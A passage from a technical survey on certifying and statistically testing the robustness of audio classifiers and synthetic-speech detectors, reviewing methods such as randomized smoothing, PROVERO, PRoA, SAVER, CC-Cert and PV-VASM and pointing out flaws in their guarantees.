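which is 3.9m for pA = 0.99. With m = 0.25, this would cover filters that halve the power at 2.1 kHz in a 16 kHz recording. On ImageNet, they certified 51.6% of images against a wide range of blurs, and the strongest attack they tried left 52.6% correct. The certificate was therefore almost as good as it could have been, which is rarely true of L2 certificates.

Most audio filters have a different shape, and applying one twice gives a steeper filter that no single setting can reproduce. An ideal filter that deletes everything above a cut-off frequency is a special case. Two of them in a row act like the one with the lower cut-off, which does not satisfy the one-to-one requirement in *TSS*. But a direct argument, not from that paper, still gives a certificate. If the tester draws a random cut-off C and the attacker has already used a cut-off of a, every copy with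 C below a is the same as before. Label A therefore keeps more than half of the votes as long as

pA − Pr[C > a] > 1/2.

For C spread evenly between 2 and 8 kHz and pA = 0.99, this covers every cut-off from about 5.1 kHz upwards.

**Time stretching.** Software generally can't reverse a time stretch exactly, although in principle speeding a clip up by 10% and then slowing it down by the same factor should restore it. Simple resampling has to estimate values between samples, and speeding up a 16 kHz recording by 25% loses everything above 6.4 kHz. Programs that keep the pitch constant usually cut the sound into overlapping frames and put them back together at a different spacing, which also does not reverse exactly.

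Ignoring interpolation errors can produce false certificates. Fischer and colleagues deliberately ignored them for rotated images, which also require interpolation. For 14 of 30 CIFAR-10 images, they found a rotation within the supposedly certified radius that changed the smoothed classifier's answer.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues instead use a grid of settings and certify the transformed input at each grid point with ordinary additive noise, which gives a radius for each. The whole range is safe if every setting between grid points gives an input within the smallest of these radii of the input at the nearest grid point. For rotations on CIFAR-10, they describe a run with 556 grid points. Speed changes in audio would need far more, because even a small change displaces the later samples. For a one-second clip with most of its energy near 1 kHz, a speed range of ±10% would take about 700,000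 grid points at the best median keyword radius. At the SNR of 34 dB that AudioPure certified for some clips, it would still take about 18,000, each needing its own vote.

Even on images, the result was not clearly an improvement. For scaling by up to 30% on ImageNet, Li, Rimanic and colleagues certified 26.4% of images. The smoothed classifier got 36.4% right under their strongest attack, while an ordinary network without a certificate got 49.8% right.

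**Pitch shifting.** In theory, two successive pitch shifts equal one shift by the sum of their semitones, but many programs shift pitch by stretching the clip and resampling it, so they have the same errors. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to general transformations of images, but according to Korzh and colleagues, it needs an additional network to represent the transformation and does not scale to large data sets. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) also avoids the composition condition, but it gives up the worst-case guarantee and estimates how often random pitch shifts and stretches cause classification errors.

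A single room echo adds a quieter, later copy of the sound. Applying an echo twice produces more than one added copy, so two single echoes do not compose into another single echo. A room's full effect is a long filter called its impulse response, and applying two such filters in a row is equivalent to applying one combined filter. But an impulse response that lasts 0.3 seconds has 4,800 samples at 16 kHz, and the tester would need to add random noise to all of them.

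The more settings change at once, the less each can change within the certificate. Smoothing over one setting avoids this problem, but an equaliser can have many. Suppose it multiplies each of ten frequency bands by its own gain, so that gains applied to the same band add in decibels. With noise of 2.6 dB per band and pA = 0.99, the certificate covers any set of gains, in decibels, whose squares add up to less than 6.1². If all ten bands change equally, each can change by only 1.9 dB. With 4,800 independent gains, the limit would be 0.09 dB each.

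### Changes hidden by louder sounds

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies harder to hear. In 2019, Qin and colleagues used this effect to hide changes to speech recordings that made a speech recognition model output sentences they had chosen. These changes were still additions to the waveform, so an L2 certificate with a large enough radius would cover them.

The L2 norm counts energy equally at every frequency and moment, but human hearing does not. A high-energy change can be inaudible under a loud vowel, while a much weaker one is obvious in a silent passage. A certified radius based on what listeners notice in silence is therefore too small to cover the larger changes that are inaudible under speech.

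### Playing an attack through a room

An attacker who plays a sound through a loudspeaker cannot control the exact samples that the microphone records, but the attack can still work. *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested a system that checks whether a caller is live, has the right voice, and reads the requested text. A person spoke the text normally while a nearby laptop played a disturbance designed to make the voice match someone else's. The same disturbance worked for different sentences. Designing it required full access to the voice-matching network, but not to the other two checks.

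In digital tests with 40 speakers, the attack succeeded in 98.65% of cases when the two speakers were the same sex and 96.40% when they were not. The average SNRs were 23.7 and 22.3 dB, respectively. In a meeting room, the attack fooled the speaker check in every reported same-sex trial and raised a speech recogniser's error rate only from 11.4% to 15.0%. Ordinary noise with the same peak level raised the error rate to 17.8%.

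The physical test used three volunteers and one room. The 100% figure also applies only to the speaker check. The detector of replayed recordings accepted 67.7% of the attack recordings, so about a third would have failed at that stage. It accepted 37.7% of recordings from earlier attacks, which played the whole altered recording through a loudspeaker.

In this case, the disturbance is again simply added to the recording, because the room affects the live voice the same way with or without it. A certificate for the microphone recording could in principle cover it. But the published certificates for speaker recognition reach an SNR of about 75 dB, and covering the digital version of this attack would require a radius several hundred times larger. If someone instead plays a complete recording through a loudspeaker, the room changes all of it, so a certificate for the original file does not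 apply to what the microphone records.

### Chains of ordinary processing

An attacker may be able to fool a classifier with ordinary audio processing. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) describe how their company, Resemble AI, searches for sequences of everyday processing steps that fool its own detector of synthetic speech. The steps include compression, background noise, reverberation and the effects of internet calls. The search draws on a library of 35 types of processing, with about 110 variants in total, and uses only the detector's scores.

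A chain counts only if the words and the speaker remain recognisable. The program transcribes the recording before and after processing, and the word error rate between the two transcripts must be below 15%. The similarity between the speaker embeddings before and after must be above 0.80. From eight recordings, four genuine and four synthetic, the search produced 17,405 candidate chains of two or three steps, of which 4,847 passed both tests.

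The 100 chains with the largest effects all made genuine speech look synthetic. One two-step chain moved the score of a genuine recording by 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone could use such a chain to discredit a genuine recording. Müller and colleagues conjecture that the processing leaves traces resembling the faults of early speech synthesis.

The order of the steps mattered too. In one chain, a step with little effect on its own came before a compression step, which then had the largest effect observed for that type of compression. Testing or certifying each change separately would miss this.

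Eight recordings are too few to estimate how often the detector fails, and the results come from a vendor testing its own product. Müller and colleagues also propose a learning program to find longer chains, but they have not yet evaluated the program.

The search is not a certificate even for its own library, because it extends only the most effective chains from each round. Trying every chain of one or two steps would take about 12,000 queries per recording, about as many as one smoothing certificate. If every step always gave the same result, this would show whether any of those chains, at the settings tested, changes the classifier's decision. Steps that add random noise or drop random packets would require repeated trials. With three steps, the number of chains rises to about 1.3 million.

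Resemble AI adds the successful chains to the detector's training data and then reruns the search, but Müller and colleagues report no scores from before and after retraining.

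## Estimating how often random changes flip a classifier

A statistical test can cover compression, room echo, lost packets and any sequence of these changes, because it needs no formula for how two changes combine. The tester draws changes at random, counts how often they flip the original classifier's answer, and derives an upper limit on the flip rate. The limit does not cover a change that someone picks on purpose.

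### A run without flips

Suppose the true flip rate is p and the draws are independent. The chance that n draws all leave the answer unchanged is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were ε or more, this chance would be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. A tester who sees no flips can therefore claim that p is below ε, and the risk of a false claim is at most α if (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ α. Solving for n gives the zero-failure rule:

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

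Papers on these methods usually write δ for the failure level α. With α = 0.001, the rule requires these numbers of draws:

| Claim about the flip rate | Draws needed, all without a flip |
|---|---|
| below 5% | 135 |
| below 1% | 688 |
| below 0.1% | 6,905 |
| below 0.01% | 69,075 |
| below one in a billion | about 6.9 billion |

The same calculation sets the ceiling on certified radii in randomised smoothing, where 10,000 unanimous votes put the share of other answers below 0.07%.

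The rule allows no flips. A tester who wants to allow one can make 9,230 draws instead of 6,905, but must decide this before starting. Someone who plans 6,905 draws, sees one flip and then continues to 9,230 gets two chances to pass, which raises the risk of a false claim from 0.1% to about 0.17%.

The number of trials required does not depend on the number of audio samples in the recording, because each trial gives only a yes or a no. A five-second clip needs the same 6,905 trials as a one-second clip. The type of change does not matter either, as long as the tester can draw from its distribution.

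The choice of distribution matters a great deal, though. Drawing uniformly from all changes with an L2 norm of up to r almost always gives a change with a norm close to r, because in 16,000 dimensions nearly all of the ball's volume lies near its surface. Only about one draw in nine million has a norm below 0.999r. To include smaller changes, the tester has to draw the size first and then the direction.

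The tester also has to decide whether the rate applies to one recording or to many. Testing each of the 5,074 keyword clips in Park and colleagues' test set separately would take 35 million queries. Drawing a new recording for each change takes only 6,905 queries in total, but even if the overall flip rate is below 0.1%, the classifier could still flip on every change to an occasional recording.

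### PROVERO: easy questions first

The zero-failure rule gives no verdict on a recording whose label flips now and then. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, describe PROVERO, a tool that decides whether the flip rate is at most θ or above θ + η. Estimating the rate directly to a precision of η = 0.001 would take 55 million draws by their formula, even at α = 0.01. PROVERO saves draws by trying easier questions first. Its basic test distinguishes a rate of at most θ₁ from a rate above θ₂, using

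N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/α′)

draws, where α′ is this test's share of the failure level. The wider the gap between θ₁ and θ₂, the fewer draws it needs.

PROVERO begins with the widest gaps, from 0 to θ and from θ + η to 1. A low enough count in the lower test ends the search with "yes", and a high enough count in the upper test ends it with "no". Otherwise, PROVERO halves both gaps by moving their outer ends towards the threshold, then tests again. It runs the test between θ and θ + η, which needs the most draws, only if the others don't settle the question. It divides α equally among all the tests it might run, so their risks add up to at most α. In one example, with a true rate of 30% and a threshold of 10%, it needed 4,246 draws instead of 55 million.

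The proof uses Chernoff bounds, which limit how far an observed share is likely to differ from the true one. It holds for any distribution of changes and any classifier whose answers do not depend on earlier queries. But a "yes" rules out only flip rates above θ + η. If both are set to 0.001, a network that passes may still have a flip rate of 0.2%.

At that setting, PROVERO took about 658,000 draws per image on average for VGG16, a large image network, which is far more than needed. A fixed run of about 33,000 draws can distinguish a flip rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, with at most a 1% risk of error in each direction, if the tester uses exact binomial probabilities. At the same risk, 2,301 draws without a flip are enough to rule out rates above 0.2%.

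### PRoA: stopping as soon as the answer is clear

*PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) tests rotations, shifts, blurring and colour changes. It calls these functional changes because each applies a function with a few random settings to the whole image. A random gain or filter would be an audio equivalent.

The program compares the classifier's scores before and after the image is altered. Let d be half the gap between the two highest scores for the original image. If no score moves by d or more, the top class can't change, so the program counts the altered image as stable. This test is conservative, sometimes absurdly so. If the alteration changes the top two scores from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2, the classifier's confidence in its answer has risen, but the program counts a failure. Comparing labels would avoid this and would not require scores.

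PRoA checks the result as the draws come in and stops when it is clear. Ordinary confidence limits do not allow for such repeated checks, so Zhang and colleagues use a version of Hoeffding's inequality that holds at every n simultaneously. With probability at least 1 − α, the observed stable share never differs from the true one by more than

w(n) = √( (0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/α)/1.8) / n ).

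If the tolerated flip rate is τ, the program certifies the image when the observed share minus w(n) reaches 1 − τ, and rejects it when the share plus w(n) falls below 1 − τ. This guarantee also holds for any distribution.

Being able to stop at any time requires many more draws when flips are rare. To show a flip rate below 5% at α = 0.001, PRoA needs about 3,300 draws even if every altered image is stable, compared with 135 for the zero-failure rule. This is partly because w(n), unlike an exact binomial limit, does not get narrower when nearly all the results agree.

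On CIFAR-10, with a tolerance of 5% and α = 0.0001, an ordinarily trained network was certified on 79.4% of images for random shifts of up to 30%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a grid of shifts on each image, and only 62.8% of images passed at every point. Most of the difference probably comes from images that tolerate nearly every shift but fail at one or more points on the grid. Some may come from images that the network labels wrongly but consistently, since the program measures stability against the network's original scores.

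Zhang and colleagues certified a flip rate below 5% under rotation for 57.8% of ImageNet images, but they mistakenly describe this figure as the share with a flip rate above 5%.

### SAVER: a safe set for the outputs

A tester may care about more than the label, such as whether the right word still scores well above the others. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) lets the user specify a set of acceptable outputs. The toolbox computes each output's signed distance from the edge of the set, negative inside and positive outside, and offers two ways to choose the number of draws.

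The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality bounds the error in the whole distribution of distances at once. For an error of at most e, it requires

N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2e²).

The alternative, scenario optimisation, looks only at the largest distance seen. If that distance is zero or less, the output stays inside the set with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If it is positive, enlarging the set by that distance gives one that meets the requirement. The toolbox uses

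N ≥ (1/ε) · (e/(e − 1)) · (ln(1/α) + 1),

where e is now the constant 2.718. For ε = α = 0.001, this comes to 12,510 draws. The zero-failure rule's 6,905 would do just as well, even for the enlarged set. The set is too small only if all the draws fall short of the distance that a share ε of outputs exceeds, and the chance of that is (1 − ε)ⁿ.

In one test, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues added strong noise to a picture of a handwritten 7 and required the network to recognise it 99% of the time. The DKW bound required 38,005 draws and the scenario bound 1,251, and the toolbox reported that the network did not meet the requirement. This result needs checking, because the inequality printed in the paper defines the safe set as the outputs in which 7 has the lowest of the ten scores. If the code has the same sign error, a network that correctly recognises the 7 would be expected to fail the test.

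The DKW version also overstates the guarantee when it resizes a set. In a simulation, an aircraft taxiing by camera had to stay within one metre of the centreline at least 90% of the time, but it did not. The DKW method widened the limit by 0.9 metres and the scenario method by 1.25 metres. However, the DKW calculation did not subtract its allowed error of ten percentage points, so its wider limit is guaranteed for only 80% of runs.

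All these counting methods can establish that a flip rate is below 0.1% with 99.9% confidence, without assuming any shape for the distribution. CC-Cert, which has since been extended to audio, works towards the same kind of limit with a different inequality. Their costs for a recording that never flips are very different:

| Method | Draws if none flips | What the extra draws buy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure rule | 6,905 | – |
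| SAVER, scenario bound | 12,510 | nothing in this case |
| PROVERO, θ = 0.001 and η = 0.0001 | about 20,000 | a verdict even if some draws flip |
| SAVER, DKW bound | 3,800,452 | limits on the whole distribution of outputs |
| PRoA | about 8.7 million | freedom to stop at any time |

The figures for PROVERO and PRoA are calculated from their published formulas. None of the experiments in these papers used audio.

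### Flips too rare to count

Counting flips over random changes becomes impractical when the tolerable flip rate is very small. Aviation authorities, for example, require the probability of the most serious failures to stay below one in a billion per hour of operation. Two methods try to estimate such rates from far fewer random changes than counting requires, and both need the classifier's scores.

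Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, approach a rare flip in stages. Let s be the best rival's score minus the score of the original label, so that the answer flips when s reaches zero. Their method is called adaptive multi-level splitting:

1. Draw N random changes and compute s for each.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest values of s, and take the lowest value among them as the new level.
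3. Copy the survivors until there are N again, and move each copy by a random walk that rejects any step below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, and multiply the shares kept in each round.

If nine rounds each keep 10% of the changes and 30% of the changes in the tenth round flip the answer, the estimated rate is 0.1⁹ × 0.3, or three in ten billion. When no flip exists, the level never reaches zero, so the program stops and reports a rate of zero once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

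Webb and colleagues tested the splitting method on a small network that judges whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 properties of this network, finding that 172 could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while ten billion ordinary random draws missed the eight rarest. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, and the ordinary draws took about 3 minutes. But with 10,000 changes and 1,000 steps per random walk, each round takes ten million queries, which would take 28 hours on a remote service at a hundred queries a second.

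Finding a flip proves that one exists, but the estimated rate has no confidence limit. The estimate is provably correct on average if every round draws perfectly from the changes above the level and s has a continuous distribution, but random walks of finite length only approximate perfect draws. The two methods agreed where flips were common enough for ordinary sampling. That comparison is impossible for the rarest flips, and a small spread between repeated runs is weak evidence, because every run may miss the same isolated region of failures.

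The estimates can still provide information that a yes-or-no result would not. Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier while it was being trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. It became more robust to random changes of up to 0.2, but after about 20 passes through the training data its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline.

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, extrapolate instead. They compare a neural network to a jet engine, which regulators allow to fail if it does so rarely enough. For each of 1,000 randomly altered images, their program records the highest score given to any wrong label. It fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates the probability that a score exceeds 60%, which would be a confident error. If the fitted mean is 0.499 and the standard deviation is 0.059, 60% lies about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the failure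 probability is about 4%.

The scores often do not follow a normal distribution. On CIFAR-10, they passed a test of normality for only 1,282 of 10,000 images. For the rest, the program applies a Box–Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a suitable power, and tests again. If they fail again, it gives no estimate. With the transformation, it produced an estimate for 90% of the images. The average failure probability was 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks.

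Levy and Katz say that the normality test guarantees that the result is sound, but a test on 1,000 points reveals little about events rarer than one in a thousand. Suppose 99.9% of altered images have normally distributed scores far below the threshold, and the classifier confidently mislabels the other 0.1%. In 37% of runs, the 1,000 draws would include none of these errors. The sampled scores could then pass the test, and the program might report a failure probability of nearly zero.

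*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal to use RoMA in AI regulation, acknowledges that the formal guarantees break down when the scores are not normal, but cites a test in which the robustness estimates remained accurate. The estimates were 94.44% and 93.94%, compared with 94.61% and 93.84% from exhaustive enumeration. But failures were common in this test, at about 6%, and a few thousand ordinary random draws would measure that rate just as well. The test doesn't show how accurate the extrapolation is for rare failures, which are the reason to extrapolate.

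### An attack close to a recording that almost never flips

A classifier might label a one-second clip correctly unless each of the first 100 samples lies above its original value. Random Gaussian noise raises all 100 with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰, so no feasible number of random trials would produce a flip. But an attacker only has to raise each of those samples by one step of the 16-bit format. This change has an L2 norm of 0.0003, which gives an SNR of 92 dB for a clip with a root-mean-square level of 0.1. In a finer format, a smaller change would work.

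This classifier is contrived, but the linear toy classifier described earlier has the same problem in milder form. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 and the flat decision boundary lies six standard deviations away. A random change then flips the answer about once in a billion draws. The boundary is at a distance of 0.006, while a typical noise draw has a norm of 0.126, so an attacker can flip the answer with a change 21 times smaller than a typical random one. For a five-second clip, the factor rises to 47, but random changes still flip the answer about once in a billion draws.

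Smoothing draws the same kind of sample but can give a worst-case guarantee, because the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier's output at x + δ depends on that single point, which random draws around x will practically never hit. The smoothed classifier instead takes a vote over noisy copies of x + δ. Their distribution overlaps with that of the noisy copies of x, so the votes at x provide information about the vote at x + δ.

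Suppose that 10,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.01 all receive the same label. We can then conclude, with 99.9% confidence in each claim, that noise of this kind flips the base classifier less than 0.07% of the time, and that no change with an L2 norm below 0.032 alters the smoothed classifier's answer. Both claims are true of the contrived classifier. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.032 over the 100 critical samples, the chance that a noisy copy has all of them raised is about four in 10²¹, so the vote barely changes, even though a much smaller change is enough to make the base classifier give the wrong answer.

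A tester can bound how often random changes flip a classifier by drawing random compression settings or single echoes, but generally has no theorem for turning the classifier's outputs on those samples into a guarantee for every setting.

A low flip rate helps with smoothing. Baluta and colleagues point out that, of two base classifiers for a smoothed system, the better choice is the one with fewer flips around the input, even if its nearest flip is closer to the input.

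An image that withstands stronger random noise also tends to be harder to attack. Baluta and colleagues used PROVERO to find the largest change at which an image still passed with a threshold of 0.1%. Across 38 networks, with 25 images each, this size had an average correlation of 0.86 with the smallest change that a standard gradient attack needed. If the same pattern holds for audio, random tests can help to rank recordings or models, but a correlation does not rule out an attack of any particular size.

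### CLEVER's estimate of the nearest flip

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates the distance from an input x to the nearest flip instead of the flip rate. It builds on the sound argument that if m(x) is the predicted label's margin over a rival label and L is the Lipschitz constant of m near x, the rival can't overtake the predicted label within a distance of m(x)/L.

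To estimate L, the largest gradient of m in the neighbourhood, the program picks batches of random points near x, computes the size of the gradient at each point, and records the maximum of each batch. According to extreme value theory, if the gradient size has a finite upper limit, the distribution of these maxima approaches a reverse Weibull distribution as the batches grow. The program fits a reverse Weibull to the recorded maxima, takes its upper end as the estimate of L, and divides m(x) by that estimate.

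This argument becomes exact only for infinitely large batches, and it gives no bound on the error at the batch sizes used. If the gradient is large only in a tiny region, random points will miss that region, just as they miss the flips of the contrived classifier. The estimate of L is then too low and the distance too high. CLEVER also requires gradients, so it is not a black-box method.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Security requires a distance within which no attack can succeed, and an overestimate gives false assurance. His example is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients give little information about how its answers change. If a network rounds its input to a few levels, for instance, its output is flat almost everywhere, with jumps between the flat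 regions, so the sampled gradients are close to zero and CLEVER returns the largest distance it allows. Webb and colleagues add that CLEVER's supposed lower limit is often larger than a change already known to fool the network.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a follow-up paper, replies that the method uses the raw scores before they are converted to probabilities, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients. It adds that the method samples many points, so it is likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. For layers such as rounding, the paper computes the gradient from a smooth approximation. These measures address particular kinds of masking, but they don't answer Goodfellow's main objection, because even a better estimate comes without a stated probability of being wrong.

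### Which claim is more useful

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the field, observes that most research on robustness concerns the worst case. Advocates of probabilistic robustness consider this the wrong priority for many systems. Mangal and colleagues doubt that worst-case robustness is a realistic demand, as do Webb and colleagues, who add that finding one counterexample with a verifier doesn't show how common counterexamples are. A manufacturer deciding whether to release a product needs to know that rate. Zhang and colleagues cite an international guide to safety standards, which accepts that some risk always remains.

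*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) extends the argument to training. Training on ordinary examples gives accurate but brittle networks, while training against the worst change in a neighbourhood (adversarial training) makes them more robust but somewhat less accurate. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the network to be right on most changes, ignoring a small share of the hardest. In theory, this can require no more training data than ordinary learning, whereas adversarial training can require arbitrarily more. It also takes less computing than adversarial training. Researchers have continued this work with a standardised benchmark, *PRBench* (2025), and with *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026).

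The usefulness of a flip rate depends on where the changes come from. Wang and colleagues report that DIN SPEC 92001-2, a German specification, treats resistance to deliberate attacks and resistance to corrupted data as separate properties. For a keyword spotter in a noisy kitchen, users will notice the flip rate under realistic noise and echo, and a certificate covering every change at 66 dB SNR is of little use to them. For a speaker check at a bank or a detector of synthetic speech, an attacker has a reason to look for rare failures, may be able to try thousands of changes, and needs only one to work. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the counterexamples may form a set with probability zero.

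Even without an attacker, the flip rate applies only to the distribution that the tester chose. If the tester draws room echoes from recordings of offices and the device is used in a tiled bathroom, 6,905 trials without a flip do not bound the flip rate there. The acceptable rate also depends on how often people use the system. At a flip rate of 0.1%, a voice service that handles a million commands a day would give about a thousand altered answers daily.

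## Failure-rate bounds for detectors of synthetic speech

A detector of synthetic speech scores each recording and labels it genuine or fake. By the zero-failure rule, a tester who accepts at most a one-in-a-million risk of a false claim needs about 1.4 million error-free draws to claim an error rate below one in 100,000. In *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, Kushnir and colleagues report certificates at this level from only 20,000 draws per recording. Their method, PV-VASM, extends CC-Cert, a method for images, and uses the detector's scores as well as its labels.

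### How CC-Cert bounds failures it has not seen

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, measure how far the scores move when a random transformation alters an image. Let Z be the largest change in any class score. As in PRoA, the label cannot change while Z is below d, half the gap between the original image's two highest scores. For any positive number t,

Pr[Z ≥ d] ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td),

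where E stands for the expected value. The inequality holds because e^(tZ) is never negative and is at least e^(td) whenever Z reaches d. Suppose that d is 0.4 and every transformation moves the scores by exactly 0.1. With t = 50, the bound is e⁻¹⁵, or about three in ten million.

The program has to estimate the expected value from samples, and the estimate may be too low. CC-Cert therefore adds a safety margin:

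1. Draw n random transformations and average e^(t(Z − d)) over them.
2. Do this for many values of t and keep the smallest average.
3. Repeat both steps for k independent batches and keep the largest result.
4. Divide it by δ, a number below 1, such as 0.9.

For a fixed t, the final figure is too low only if all k batch averages fall below δ times the expected value. The probability of this is at most

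p = ( 1 / (1 + n(1 − δ)²/c²) )^k,

where c is the coefficient of variation of e^(tZ), meaning its standard deviation divided by its mean. A large c means that the mean depends heavily on rare, large values, which a batch can easily miss. With 20 batches of 1,000 draws and δ = 0.9, p depends on c as follows:

| Coefficient of variation c | Limit p on the chance of a bound that is too low |
|---|---|
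| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 98% |

The formula requires t to be chosen in advance, but the program chooses it after seeing the scores. Multiplying p by the number of values tried would correct for this, and would weaken the result only slightly when p is as small as in the first row.

The value of c matters far more, and Pautov and colleagues assume that it is about 1. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) makes the same assumption and also misprints c as the variance divided by the mean.

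Pautov and colleagues used 30 batches of 200 draws to certify failure rates below one in ten billion. For rotations of up to 10°, 64.6% of CIFAR-10 images received such a certificate, while 73.4% kept the right label at all 20 rotations on a grid. They point out that their method, CC-Cert, gives lower bounds than Clopper–Pearson with fewer samples because it uses the whole distribution of Z. In two tests that combined scaling with brightness changes, however, the certified share was slightly higher than the share that passed the grid test (10.4% against 10.2%, and 13.4% against 13.0%). If both figures come from the same 500 images, at least one certified image in the first test and two in the second failed at a grid point. These images may fail only at the very edge of the permitted range, or their certificates may be false.

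### PV-VASM on altered recordings

A speech detector has only two labels, so PV-VASM can work with the decision threshold directly. Let Z now be the detector's score for "genuine". The detector misclassifies a genuine recording when Z falls below 1/2, and for any negative t,

Pr[Z < 1/2] ≤ E[e^(tZ)] · e^(−t/2).

For a fake recording, t is positive. The program again divides the largest of k batch averages by δ = 0.9. Unlike CC-Cert, it then estimates c from all the scores and uses McKay's approximation to compute an upper limit on c. It issues a certificate if the bound on the error rate is below a chosen threshold and p, calculated with this upper limit, is below α/2. The other half of α covers the risk that the upper limit is too low.

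Kushnir and colleagues tested Wav2Vec2-AASIST, which combines a general speech network with one built to detect spoofing. They used 300 clips from ASVspoof 5, a public collection of genuine and synthetic speech, and verified only clips that the detector labelled correctly before any alteration. They set α to one in a million. The table shows the certified share of clips, using batches of 1,000 draws.

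| Random change | Draws per clip | Error rate below 10⁻⁵ | Below 10⁻³ | Below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, −10 to +10 dB | 20,000 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Low-pass filter, cut-off 2.5–3 kHz | 20,000 | 97.7% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Gain, −10 to +20 dB | 20,000 | 88.0% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| High-pass filter, cut-off 0.5–1 kHz | 20,000 | 84.3% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| Time stretch, factor 0.75–1.35 | 20,000 | 81.0% | 82.3% | 89.0% |
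| Pitch shift, up to 6 semitones | 20,000 | 58.7% | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| Gain, low-pass filter and hiss together | 20,000 | 57.3% | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| Background noise, SNR 15–30 dB | 6,000 | 34.7% | 35.3% | 46.0% |
| Room echo | 20,000 | 8.0% | 8.3% | 11.0% |

The detector was trained on all these kinds of processing, but the low-pass and high-pass filters in the test went beyond the training range. The low-pass filters in training, for example, cut off no lower than 3.4 kHz. Even with band-pass filters drawn from the full training range, only 0.3% of clips were certified at 10⁻⁵, compared with 94.3% for a narrower selection.

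A clip can go uncertified even if the detector rarely gets it wrong. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be far above the true error rate, and that it can be hard to tell an overcautious bound from a weak detector. Background noise was also at a disadvantage because it was tested with fewer draws. With six batches of 1,000, p is below α/2 only if the upper limit on c is below 0.99, whereas with 20 batches the limit can be as high as 3.06. For background noise, p averaged 0.18, but a certificate requires p to be below one in two million.

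### A detector that fails once in 10,000 draws

The following analysis, which is not in the PV-VASM paper, tests whether 20,000 draws can support a threshold of 10⁻⁵ with a risk of one in a million.

Suppose a detector gives a genuine recording a perfect score of 1 after almost every random change, but a score of 0 after one change in 10,000. A single corrupted file in a library of 10,000 room responses could have this effect. The probability that 20,000 draws include no failure is

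(1 − 0.0001)^20,000 = 13.5%.

If none of the 20,000 draws is a failure, every score is 1 and the estimate of c is zero. PV-VASM allows t to go down to −50, which gives a bound of e⁻²⁵/0.9, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. It therefore certifies the clip at 10⁻⁵, although the true error rate is 10⁻⁴. The chance of drawing no failures is 13.5%, so the risk of a false certificate is at least that high, about 135,000 times the stated α. A single failure would have raised the bound to 7%.

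The formula for p is correct. At t = −50, the true coefficient of variation, c, is about 100, and the formula then allows a 98% chance that the bound is too low. But you can't tell from a sample without failures that c is so large. CC-Cert has the same weakness. With its 6,000 draws, it would miss a failure of this kind 55% of the time, and it could then certify a failure rate below 10⁻¹⁰.

Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can use 20,000 failure-free draws to establish an upper limit of 10⁻⁵ on the failure rate at this confidence. By the same argument that caps certified radii, the lowest possible limit is 0.00069. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for many kinds of event at once. If K kinds have not occurred in n draws, no universally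 valid upper limit on the probability of the most likely one can be of smaller order than ln(K/α)/n. With K = 1, n = 20,000 and α = 10⁻⁶, this expression is also 0.00069.

Using scores does not remove this limit, because in a test run that finds no errors, the failing detector's scores are identical to those of a perfect one. Scores help only if they change as the input approaches an error, for example by drifting towards 1/2 as a pitch shift grows. Many detectors may behave this way under many transformations, but a black-box tester cannot assume that they do.

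### McKay's approximation and the bootstrap

The claim at 10⁻⁵ therefore depends on McKay's approximation giving a valid upper limit on c. *The Distribution of McKay's Approximation for the Coefficient of Variation* (Forkman and Verrill, 2008) defines the approximation for normally distributed observations and describes it as intended for a c below 1/3. PV-VASM issues certificates with upper limits on c of up to about 3. The numbers it averages can also be far from normally distributed. At t = −50, scores between 0 and 1 become numbers between 2 × 10⁻²² and 1. For the interval, Kushnir and colleagues cite *Confidence Intervals for the Coefficient of Variation* (Payton, 1996). Payton modelled data with a gamma distribution and evaluated four approximate intervals by simulation.

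The formula in the PV-VASM paper also has an error. Solving McKay's approximation for c, with ĉ as the estimate from m draws and χ² as a low percentile of the chi-square distribution, gives approximately

upper limit = ( χ²(1 + ĉ²)/(mĉ²) − 1 )^(−1/2).

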